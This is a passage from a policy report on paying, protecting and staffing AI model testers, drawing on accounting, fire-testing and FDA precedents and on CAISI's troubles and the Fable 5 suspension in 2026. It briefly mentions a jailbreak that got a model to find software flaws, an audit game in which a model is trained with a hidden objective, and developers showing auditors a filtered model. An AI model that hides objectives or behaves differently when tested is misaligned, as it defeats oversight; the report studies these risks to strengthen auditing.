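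### Company accounts before and after Enron

Publicly traded American companies must have their accounts audited, and they pay the auditor. Until 2002, the accounting profession largely supervised itself, with audit firms reviewing one another's work. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

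Congress still let companies pay their own auditors but changed many of the rules around auditing. A committee of independent directors now appoints the auditor, so managers cannot simply dismiss one who criticizes them. Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must hand it over to another partner after five years. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms too, but it did not. The new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began inspecting the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years.

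These inspections still find many poor audits. In 2023, the PCAOB's inspectors concluded that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. An auditor with too little evidence may also have reached the right opinion. Nobody collected comparable figures before 2002, so we can't tell from these figures how much the reform improved audits.

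A comparison between countries is more informative. Some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect local audit firms, even those auditing companies listed in New York. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, found in 2016 that firms the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. This suggests that inspections make auditors tougher even when the client pays, as it did in both groups.

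Inspections only work if the auditor doesn't know what the inspectors will examine. In 2019, the SEC fined the audit firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its staff obtained confidential lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from people KPMG had hired from the PCAOB. AI evaluators and government testers already recruit from one another, so an AI law would need waiting periods for staff who move between them and strict secrecy about repeat checks.

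An AI auditor with two or three clients would feel more pressure to please them than a large accounting firm with thousands does. Accountants also have detailed rules about what counts as enough evidence, so an inspector can more easily show that an audit fell short. Brundage and colleagues recommend a PCAOB for AI, but it would begin with a harder job than the original.

### The laboratory behind Grenfell Tower's insulation

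The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a British government laboratory until 1997, when the government privatised it. Manufacturers paid it to test whether their products were safe in a fire. In June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people.

The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire published its final report in September 2024. It found that BRE's testing of external walls had suffered from unprofessional conduct, poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigour. In some cases, BRE had put keeping its customers ahead of rigour and public safety. In 2014, it tested a wall containing insulation made by Celotex, which had added fire-resistant boards where they would help the wall pass. The inquiry found that BRE was complicit, and BRE's report on the test did not mention the boards. Celotex then marketed the insulation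 for tall buildings, and builders used it on Grenfell Tower.

The inquiry traced BRE's poor work back to 1991, when the government still owned it, so public ownership had not kept its standards high. Privatisation may have made things worse by making BRE more dependent on its customers.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test products and issue certificates. In February 2025, the government agreed to create the regulator but refused to give it these two jobs, because it would then have to supervise its own work. The same objection applies to an AI agency that both tests models and licenses other testers.

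In this case, as in AI, the client prepares the thing being tested. A developer could give its auditor a model with an extra filter and sell a version without it, and an auditor that wanted to keep the contract might leave the filter out of its report. Another laboratory can repeat a fire test from a full description, but repeating a test of an AI model also requires the developer to keep the version that was tested.

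### Drug companies' fees to their regulator

A public body can depend on industry money too. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply to sell a new medicine. The fee is now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, and industry fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human medicines.

A drug company pays the FDA's fees whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it can't take its application to another American regulator. The FDA therefore has little financial reason to favour a particular applicant, unlike an auditor that hopes to keep a client. The law authorising the fees expires every five years, and this gives the industry most of its influence. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do with the money, and much of the resulting agreement concerns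 the speed of reviews. For example, the FDA aims to review 90% of standard applications for new types of drug within ten months of accepting them for review.

Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, examined the results in 2002 and found that drugs were reaching patients sooner. A somewhat higher share of new drugs had later left the market for safety reasons, but the size of the increase depended on the years compared. The FDA had also devoted a smaller share of its resources to its other work. For the first ten years, it could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, when rare side effects usually appear.

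The deadlines may have done more harm than the money. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, reviewers were cutting their work short to meet deadlines, which could also happen in an agency funded entirely by taxpayers.

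Hundreds of companies pay fees to the FDA, so it can afford to lose one. Far fewer AI companies could share the cost of a testing body. If five frontier developers paid equal shares of its budget, each would provide 20%. A developer that threatened to move abroad or stop training large models would also be threatening the jobs of the people who test it.

### Remedies an AI law could adopt

Repeat checks have the best support, because Gujarat's package included them and the comparison of inspected and uninspected accounting firms also supports them. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests, without telling the auditor which ones. If the auditor had softened the findings from five tests, the second team would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵). This team could be smaller than the auditor's, so the work would suit a government body with few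 staff. Its officials could also add some tests of their own.

If the second team found a danger that the auditor had missed, that team might just be better at drawing out the model's abilities. The government should therefore investigate such a gap rather than cut the auditor's fee automatically. It could also give auditors a model with a planted flaw and see who finds it. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had the least access to the model.

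Having a third party assign auditors would address the problem that auditors want the developer to hire them again. Gujarat could draw at random from dozens of firms, but AI may have only a handful, and some might be too busy. Before the draw, the licensing office would have to exclude firms that lacked the right expertise or had a conflict of interest. Even if only two firms remained, choosing between them at random would be worthwhile, because neither the developer nor an official could pick a favourite.

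Pooled fees would break the remaining financial link between a developer and its auditor. A law could charge each developer according to its spending on AI and pay auditors a fixed rate from the pool. Congress could write the formula into a law with no expiry date to avoid the regular negotiations that the FDA has with industry. The rate would have to cover the cost of a thorough audit, or auditors would cut corners as they did in Gujarat.

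Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. This would work best for ordinary losses, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence about which would suit AI.

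No matter how auditors are paid, the law would also have to guarantee their access to models. Brundage and colleagues warn that without such a guarantee, auditors may soften their conclusions to keep their access.

The evidence for rotating auditors is weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit on assignments did not keep auditors honest, and rotation is harder to use where there are few firms. If four firms took turns auditing a developer for three years each, a firm would return after nine years. With only two firms, each could expect the client back after three. A new auditor would also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this learning takes a long time. Keeping the same firm but changing the person in charge of the audit every few years, as accounting firms do, would preserve more of that knowledge.

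Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking, but it can also put the auditor out of business. Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. The collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four, and AI has so few auditors that it could not easily absorb a similar loss.

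The July FRONTIER bill goes to the other extreme by protecting licensed IVOs unless their misconduct is wilful. A compromise would make an auditor liable for gross negligence, up to a limit such as ten times its fee, and require it to carry insurance for that amount. The insurance would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe, so the developer, which has far more money, should remain liable for the rest.

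## Whether a government body can resist political pressure

A publicly funded tester depends on politicians rather than clients, and politicians can dismiss its director, stop it from publishing or ignore its results. This is the main objection raised by opponents of government verification, and what happened to CAISI in 2026 gave them plenty to cite.

### CAISI from April to November 2026

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then replaced him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's explanation that it decided to go in another direction while Burns was still joining. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the White House removed him. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post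 reported that the removal came after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. None of these accounts mentions complaints about Burns's competence.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's new testing agreements without saying why. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409 on hacking tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over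 who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

The halt was not complete. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about as capable as an OpenAI model released in December 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, covers another Chinese model. In late 2024, the American and British institutes had published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The halt therefore seems to have mainly affected reports on American models, where a bad result would embarrass American companies.

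Ted Budd, a Republican senator, was among the first to object. On 26 June, he asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported giving the NSA a role in testing, but argued that public findings also help private researchers and the groups that build benchmarks.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though Quartz (2026) notes that the department gave no reason for his resignation. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November.

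On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and asked him to justify the loss of both directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study them under Trump's own AI Action Plan. Khanna referred to reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but the evidence is much weaker for Fall.

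Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a 12 October report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI, so the White House was probably already involved when CAISI lost its first director.

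The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. In its story, carried by ABC News, two former government officials said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine, because there may be no order or organisation chart to request.

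### Whether the White House weakened CAISI or promoted it

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that CAISI was moved because poor coordination with the Commerce Department had kept the centre's leaders too far from decisions about AI.

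This explanation has some merit. Transformer reports that CAISI kept testing models and had some of Washington's best technical staff, but that no one in government or at the AI companies had to listen to them. Testing does not protect anyone if the reports go unread. If the move meant that CAISI's experts were present when the president's advisers discussed a new model, it could improve decisions about that model.

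But the White House could have invited the experts to its meetings without taking over their management. It could also have let them publish, since a private briefing is easier to ignore than a public finding. The promised benefits had not appeared by November. CAISI then had no permanent director, and its annual allocation was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

No published account shows that an official changed a test result. There is better evidence that politics affected who led CAISI and what the public could read. A centre can do honest work that nobody outside government sees, but outsiders cannot check whether that work is still honest, and a developer that passes a secret test gets little public credit.

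### The order that shut down Fable 5

In the best-known case of political interference in 2026, the Commerce Department made the decision, not CAISI. On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. It used export controls, which can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

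The problem was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Sexton writes in the Third Way memo that another company had found one for Fable 5 and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that the crackdown followed talks between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, which is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest investors.

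Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company believed the government was worried about a narrow jailbreak, which works only in particular circumstances, rather than a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The narrow jailbreak involved asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

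Anthropic also said that the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, though it expected that somebody eventually would. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company the same way. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but a government laboratory could have quickly checked its claim about GPT-5.5.

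The government said much less. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter from five Democrats, including Adam Schiff, it cited an undisclosed national security concern that was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". On 26 June, it let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, following what Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* as a Commerce Department review. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). No American law required this approval, and Sexton says officials never explained what had changed to make Fable 5 safe.

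CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the order, and Fall briefed officials on the model's abilities or at least received a briefing himself. Transformer nevertheless attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

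### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Sexton suspects unequal treatment. He considers GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable 5 and asks whether a phone call about a jailbreak in OpenAI's model would have led to a similar order. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon, and CAISI's first choice of director had apparently lost his job two months earlier over his connection with Anthropic.

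There are two reasons for doubt. First, Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration, though Anthropic received an order that took effect at once. Second, the government might have had a technical reason to treat the companies differently. If Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept ordinary users from more dangerous hacking abilities, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could matter more than one of GPT-5.5. Anthropic denied that the jailbreaks it had seen gave users any such abilities.

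The public cannot tell whether officials acted on the evidence, because the government published no test, threshold or comparison with other models. Even officials who had acted purely on the evidence would have no good way to prove it. This harms the government as well as Anthropic, since later decisions about AI companies will attract the same suspicion.

The senators also worried that customers such as hospitals and foreign governments may hesitate to build their systems around an American model that could suddenly become unavailable. They noted in their letter that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the order, although share prices move for many reasons. They asked the administration how it would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a company can repair, and an ability that makes a model too dangerous to release. They also asked whether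 developers with similar models would get similar treatment, and how a developer could submit evidence and appeal.

A law that answers these questions would help, but it might not have kept Fable 5 online. A few minor software flaws would hardly count as an imminent catastrophic risk under the July FRONTIER bill. But a Commerce Secretary who claimed they did could still have used the bill's 45-day provisional order, which is longer than the 18 days the Fable 5 episode lasted.

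A better rule for emergencies would involve the testers sooner. The Secretary could still stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after, say, five days unless the testing body published a finding that the danger was real and greater than the danger from models already on sale. Five days should be enough to reproduce a reported jailbreak and try the same task on a few other models. If the testers needed longer, they could ask a judge for an extension.

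### Pressure on the British and European bodies

UK AISI is part of a ministry, so it is formally no more independent than CAISI. Still, it has kept publishing, including an account of its own testing accident in July. Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI also has close ties to senior government figures. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

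UK AISI shows that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish awkward results. However, most of those results concern American companies, so British ministers have less at stake than the White House. Ministers would face a harder choice if a bad report threatened a large investment in Britain. There is no public evidence that a minister has suppressed a UK AISI report, although successful suppression might leave no such evidence.

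British ministers have put pressure on other research bodies. In July 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, to focus on defence and suggested that its funding could depend on changes. Its chief executive resigned two months later. The Turing is a charity, which gives it more formal independence than UK AISI has. Civil servants at UK AISI have some protection from arbitrary dismissal, but a minister can change UK AISI's remit by announcement, as Kyle did when he removed bias and freedom of speech from its work.

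The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis because the AI Act sets out many of its tasks. But it is a department of the European Commission, whose 27 commissioners, one from each member state, also handle trade and industrial policy. EU treaties forbid the commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, but do not stop one commissioner from objecting to another's plans. In September 2025, the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly objected because of tariff talks with the United States. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

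The United States has also put direct pressure on the Commission. In December 2025, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen digital policy, from entering the country. Both cases concern other digital laws, and neither shows that anyone has influenced the AI Office's testing. But the Commission may face similar pressure if it restricts an American model. Even if the Office's technical staff concluded that a model was too dangerous, commissioners worried about tariffs could decline to act.

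### How well legal protections work

Supporters of government testing usually respond to these problems by proposing laws to protect the testers. The events of 2026 give a rough idea of what each protection could have achieved.

| What happened | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|
| CAISI lost a director after four days | A fixed term, with dismissal only for serious misconduct or neglect |
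| CAISI stopped publishing most reviews | A legal duty to publish by a deadline |
| White House officials began to manage CAISI | An independent board outside the Commerce Department |
| The government suspended Fable 5 | Limits on the officials who can block models; protecting CAISI would not have been enough |

Protection could start with a founding statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write CAISI's role into law and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Only an act of Congress could then abolish CAISI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, but a little better. However, a statute would not have protected Burns if it let the Commerce Secretary choose and dismiss the director.

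Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has its own supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. But the president can dismiss the energy secretary too, so moving CAISI there would reduce the conflict with industry policy without protecting it much from White House pressure.

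A fixed publication schedule can protect an agency's findings better than a fixed term protects its head. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the monthly employment figures, has a four-year term, but the law lets the president end it early. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth. The bureau still published its next report on schedule in September, and the figures were even weaker.

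The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, has more protection. Its five members serve five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because it doubted that investigators could criticise a department they belonged to. The board must publish its accident reports, and it sends its budget request to Congress and the president at the same time.

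In May 2025, Trump removed Alvin Brown, a Democratic member of the National Transportation Safety Board, although the law allows its members to be removed only for cause. The same month, the Supreme Court let him keep members of two employment boards with similar protection out of office while they challenged their dismissals. An American testing body therefore should not rely on such protection alone. It would have a better case in court if it only tested models and reported on them, because judges have objected mainly to officials who exercise executive power without answering to the president. Its case would be somewhat weaker if it could also demand models from companies.

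A board is useful even if the president can dismiss its members. If one of five is removed, the other four can still speak, and removing all five attracts more attention than replacing a director. The safety board kept working after Brown left, and in January 2026 it found that failings at the Federal Aviation Administration had contributed to a collision near Washington that killed 67 people. A board makes decisions more slowly than a director. Its members could approve the testing methods and final reports but leave daily work to a director, so staff would not need a vote to begin testing a new model.

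A duty to publish is probably the most valuable of these protections, but Congress would have to draft it carefully. British law required the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic plans, to publish forecasts twice a year, but the chancellor chose when. In September 2022, the government announced large tax cuts without asking for a forecast, and a crisis in the bond market followed. Parliament closed this gap in 2024 by requiring an assessment of any sufficiently large tax or spending plan, even if the government does not ask for one.

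For AI, the duty should cover every frontier model the body tests, including American ones, and should come with a deadline, such as 30 days after release. Testers could leave out dangerous details and still publish the model's name, what they tested, how long they had and what they concluded. To classify the whole report, officials would have to tell the relevant committees of Congress that it existed and why it was secret. A president could then bury a result only if members of both parties stayed silent.

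These protections may also reduce a testing body's influence in the White House, and the body still needs the NSA's cooperation to use classified information. Elected officials also have a legitimate claim to the final decision on national security. A president who accepts a danger that the testers have publicly described is accountable for that choice, so the protections need only stop the president from changing or hiding the description.

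### Whether private auditors escape the problem

The July FRONTIER bill leaves the decision to stop a model with the Commerce Secretary, so Sexton concludes that enforcement would still be open to political pressure. For example, private organisations attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but their work apparently did nothing to stop the June order.

A government can also pressure private auditors. An official who disliked a report could delay the auditor's next licence, question its independence or send government contracts elsewhere. In 2025, Trump put similar pressure on American law firms, even though they don't need a federal licence. He issued orders against several firms that had worked for his opponents, threatening their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Nine large firms made deals with him, promising a total of about $940 million in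 free legal work. Four others sued and won in the lower courts.

The law firms' response supports having several auditors. Most of the firms gave in, but the president could not make all of them do so, whereas he needed only one instruction to stop CAISI's reports. An auditing market with two or three firms would be much less protected than the legal profession, which has hundreds. Auditors that also sell services to the government would be easier to threaten.

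Private auditors have a clearer advantage in publication. The July bill requires developers to publish redacted reports, so the White House could not stop publication by pressuring a government office. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, is a small example. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop, but Scale published the overall results when CAISI was publishing little itself. Scale's Max Fenkell still thought the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

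A developer that redacted the report might still hide some findings for its own reasons. Congress could reduce this risk by having the auditor send the full report to the Secretary, a protected public body and the committees that oversee that body. The Secretary could still make a bad decision, but people who had read the evidence would see it.

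## Staff and funding for a government body

A testing body also needs people who can draw out a frontier model's full abilities, and developers want to employ the same people. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) counts only 20 to 30 full-time employees at CAISI. The paper comes from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, so the president's critics are not alone in thinking CAISI is too small. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 models, according to the latest annual report of DSIT, its parent department.

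### Two figures for CAISI's budget

The Associated Press, in its November story carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. Sexton puts it at $15 million, a figure from a cost estimate that Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis published in May 2026 for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank.

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The $15 million figure also includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI could spend over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their technology. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so $10 million is now the better figure unless CAISI has found other money.

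The $10 million for CAISI is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes Congress's instructions that NIST spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million on CAISI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has £66 million a year, or about $88 million, according to its website. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year, about five times CAISI's whole appropriation.

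The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it also promotes the AI industry and helps apply the rest of the AI Act. The European Commission set up the office in 2024 with a planned staff of more than 140, many of whom do not test models. The Commission hired technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, with basic pay starting at roughly €50,000 a year. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing.

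### Pay in government and at developers

In 2025, most American civil servants could earn no more than $195,200 in basic pay, or normally $250,600 including bonuses. Mahmood compares these limits with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Meta has reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth up to $1.5 billion.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a technical allowance to pay more than the usual civil service scale. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary consists of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 allowance. The employer's pension contribution is 29% of base pay, with nothing added for the allowance.

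The British maximum salary is about $193,000, almost the same as the American limit on basic pay. UK AISI has still hired at least three times as many people as CAISI, so low pay cannot be the main reason CAISI is small. The comparison is imperfect because engineers in London generally earn less than those in San Francisco. UK AISI can also consider applicants of any nationality for some jobs, while American agencies usually have to hire citizens. This rules out many candidates, because most employees of AI developers are foreign nationals, according to Mahmood.

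### What a larger CAISI would cost

IFP priced two versions of CAISI. A "limited" one would cost $26 million a year and run basic tests for dangers such as weapons and hacking. An "equipped" one would cost $84 million and could do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI, including more frequent tests and analysis of foreign AI projects.

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for every employee and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. It then adds 10% for further overheads and, on that total, another 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing. Each employee therefore costs about $456,000 a year (195,200 × 1.8 × 1.1 × 1.18). Dividing a budget by this figure shows roughly how many employees the budget would support.

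| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Bill approved by the House science committee | 44 |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" CAISI | 184 |
| $100 million | The top of AFPI's range | 219 |

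The staff numbers in the first two rows are close to CAISI's actual 20 to 30, which suggests that the formula is reasonable. They also suggest that CAISI is small mainly because Congress gives it so little money, and it could not afford 100 testers even if enough good candidates applied.

IFP's figure for computing, less than $6 million of the $84 million, looks low. In July, UK AISI warned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Secure computing is especially scarce. Mahmood reports that in 2025 one American military command considered 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips a huge addition to its classified network. Commercial data centres were using tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

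The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with dedicated high-security computing. It estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The running costs overlap with IFP's estimate, but IFP gives no comparable figure for setup.

Sexton cites AFPI in support of at least $100 million a year, but Mahmood, writing for AFPI, asks for $50 million to $100 million. Mahmood compares the total funding that governments have committed to their institutes, which was $36 million in Canada, $39 million in Singapore and more than $330 million in Britain, but does not work out the cost of each task. The comparison is a good argument that CAISI needs more money, but it does not show how much more.

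Congress has not settled on a funding level either. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Roll Call reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman also wants a higher figure.

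### How many testers the work might need

Stein and colleagues expected a large country to need hundreds of public auditors, based on staffing in other industries. Another way is to estimate the number from the work the auditors would do. The following calculation is only an illustration.

Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and eight people spend six weeks testing each model for one kind of risk, such as hacking. The testing would take 6 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 1,152 person-weeks a year. If a tester works 44 weeks a year after holidays and training, that requires about 26 full-time testers. Testing for five kinds of risk would require about 130.

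CAISI's whole staff could therefore cover roughly one risk. UK AISI has nearly enough technical staff for all five, but many of them do research instead of testing new models.

The number of testers needed depends heavily on how long a test takes. If AI tools cut the time per test from six weeks to three, the body would need only 13 testers for one risk and 65 for all five. UK AISI could manage that today if it moved some researchers to testing, but CAISI still could not.

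A test could also take much more work than the illustration assumes, which is eight people working for six weeks, or about 11 people working for a month. Stein and colleagues estimate that within a few years, an adversarial test of one model might occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. At the top of that range, testing 24 models a year for a single risk would require about 236 testers.

CAISI's record suggests that its own tests have taken less than 48 person-weeks of work. It completed more than 40 evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026. At 48 person-weeks each, they would have taken up all the working time of about 25 employees, leaving nobody to write standards or brief officials.

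The sum also depends on developers spacing out their releases. If five developers each wanted a model tested during the same six weeks, testing those models for five risks would take 200 people. A body with 130 would have to delay some models, test them less thoroughly or borrow staff. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved outside experts and agreeing their contracts in advance, which would be cheaper than employing 70 extra people all year.

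At IFP's cost per employee, 130 testers plus one support worker for every eight testers would cost about $67 million a year. This is within AFPI's range and slightly below IFP's figure for an equipped CAISI, but it excludes the people who would design new tests.

### Ways to hire them

American conflict-of-interest law applies to most people a federal testing body might hire. An employee cannot work on a matter that could affect their finances, so someone with shares in OpenAI would have to sell them or stay away from tests of OpenAI's models, and probably its rivals' models too. The law also bars employees from working on matters that could affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. People who have to sell shares can often postpone the tax on their gains, but they give up any future growth in the shares, which may be worth more than their government salary.

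One way to attract them is to pay selected experts more. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let CAISI appoint up to 15 specialists outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice-president's official salary, a little under $300,000. Obernolte offered a separate amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew that too. Fifteen well-paid specialists could lead test teams, but they would make up only about a tenth of the 130 testers in the illustration. They would have to follow the usual conflict-of-interest rules, and a developer could still offer them much higher pay.

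Fixed-term posts suit people who want to work in public service without making it a career. In December 2025, the government announced the US Tech Force, which places 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Far fewer will know how to test a frontier model, but the response suggests that low pay does not deter everyone. Mahmood wants CAISI to have priority in choosing fellows.

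Every fellow soon needs another job, perhaps at a company whose model they are testing. The House bill would make this problem worse by closing CAISI five years after the bill becomes law, unless Congress renews it. A specialist who joined in the fourth year could not count on more than a year's work.

Mahmood also proposes a "Tech Force Reserve", whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This would be a poor way to staff model tests, because a developer's employee could see a rival's unreleased model and return to their own company days later. The arrangement might work for a cybersecurity expert at a bank.

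Secondments let an employee of another organisation work for the government temporarily. American agencies can already borrow people from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and the home organisation can share the cost. These secondees must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules, but they may still hesitate to criticise a developer that funds their university's research.

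A Pentagon programme also borrows people from companies, and Mahmood would extend it to AI jobs across the government. The law behind it bars secondees from seeing other companies' secrets that would be valuable to their own employer. This sensible rule would stop an OpenAI engineer from testing Anthropic's next model, and that engineer shouldn't test OpenAI's either. Developers' staff could still help build tests using models that anyone can download.

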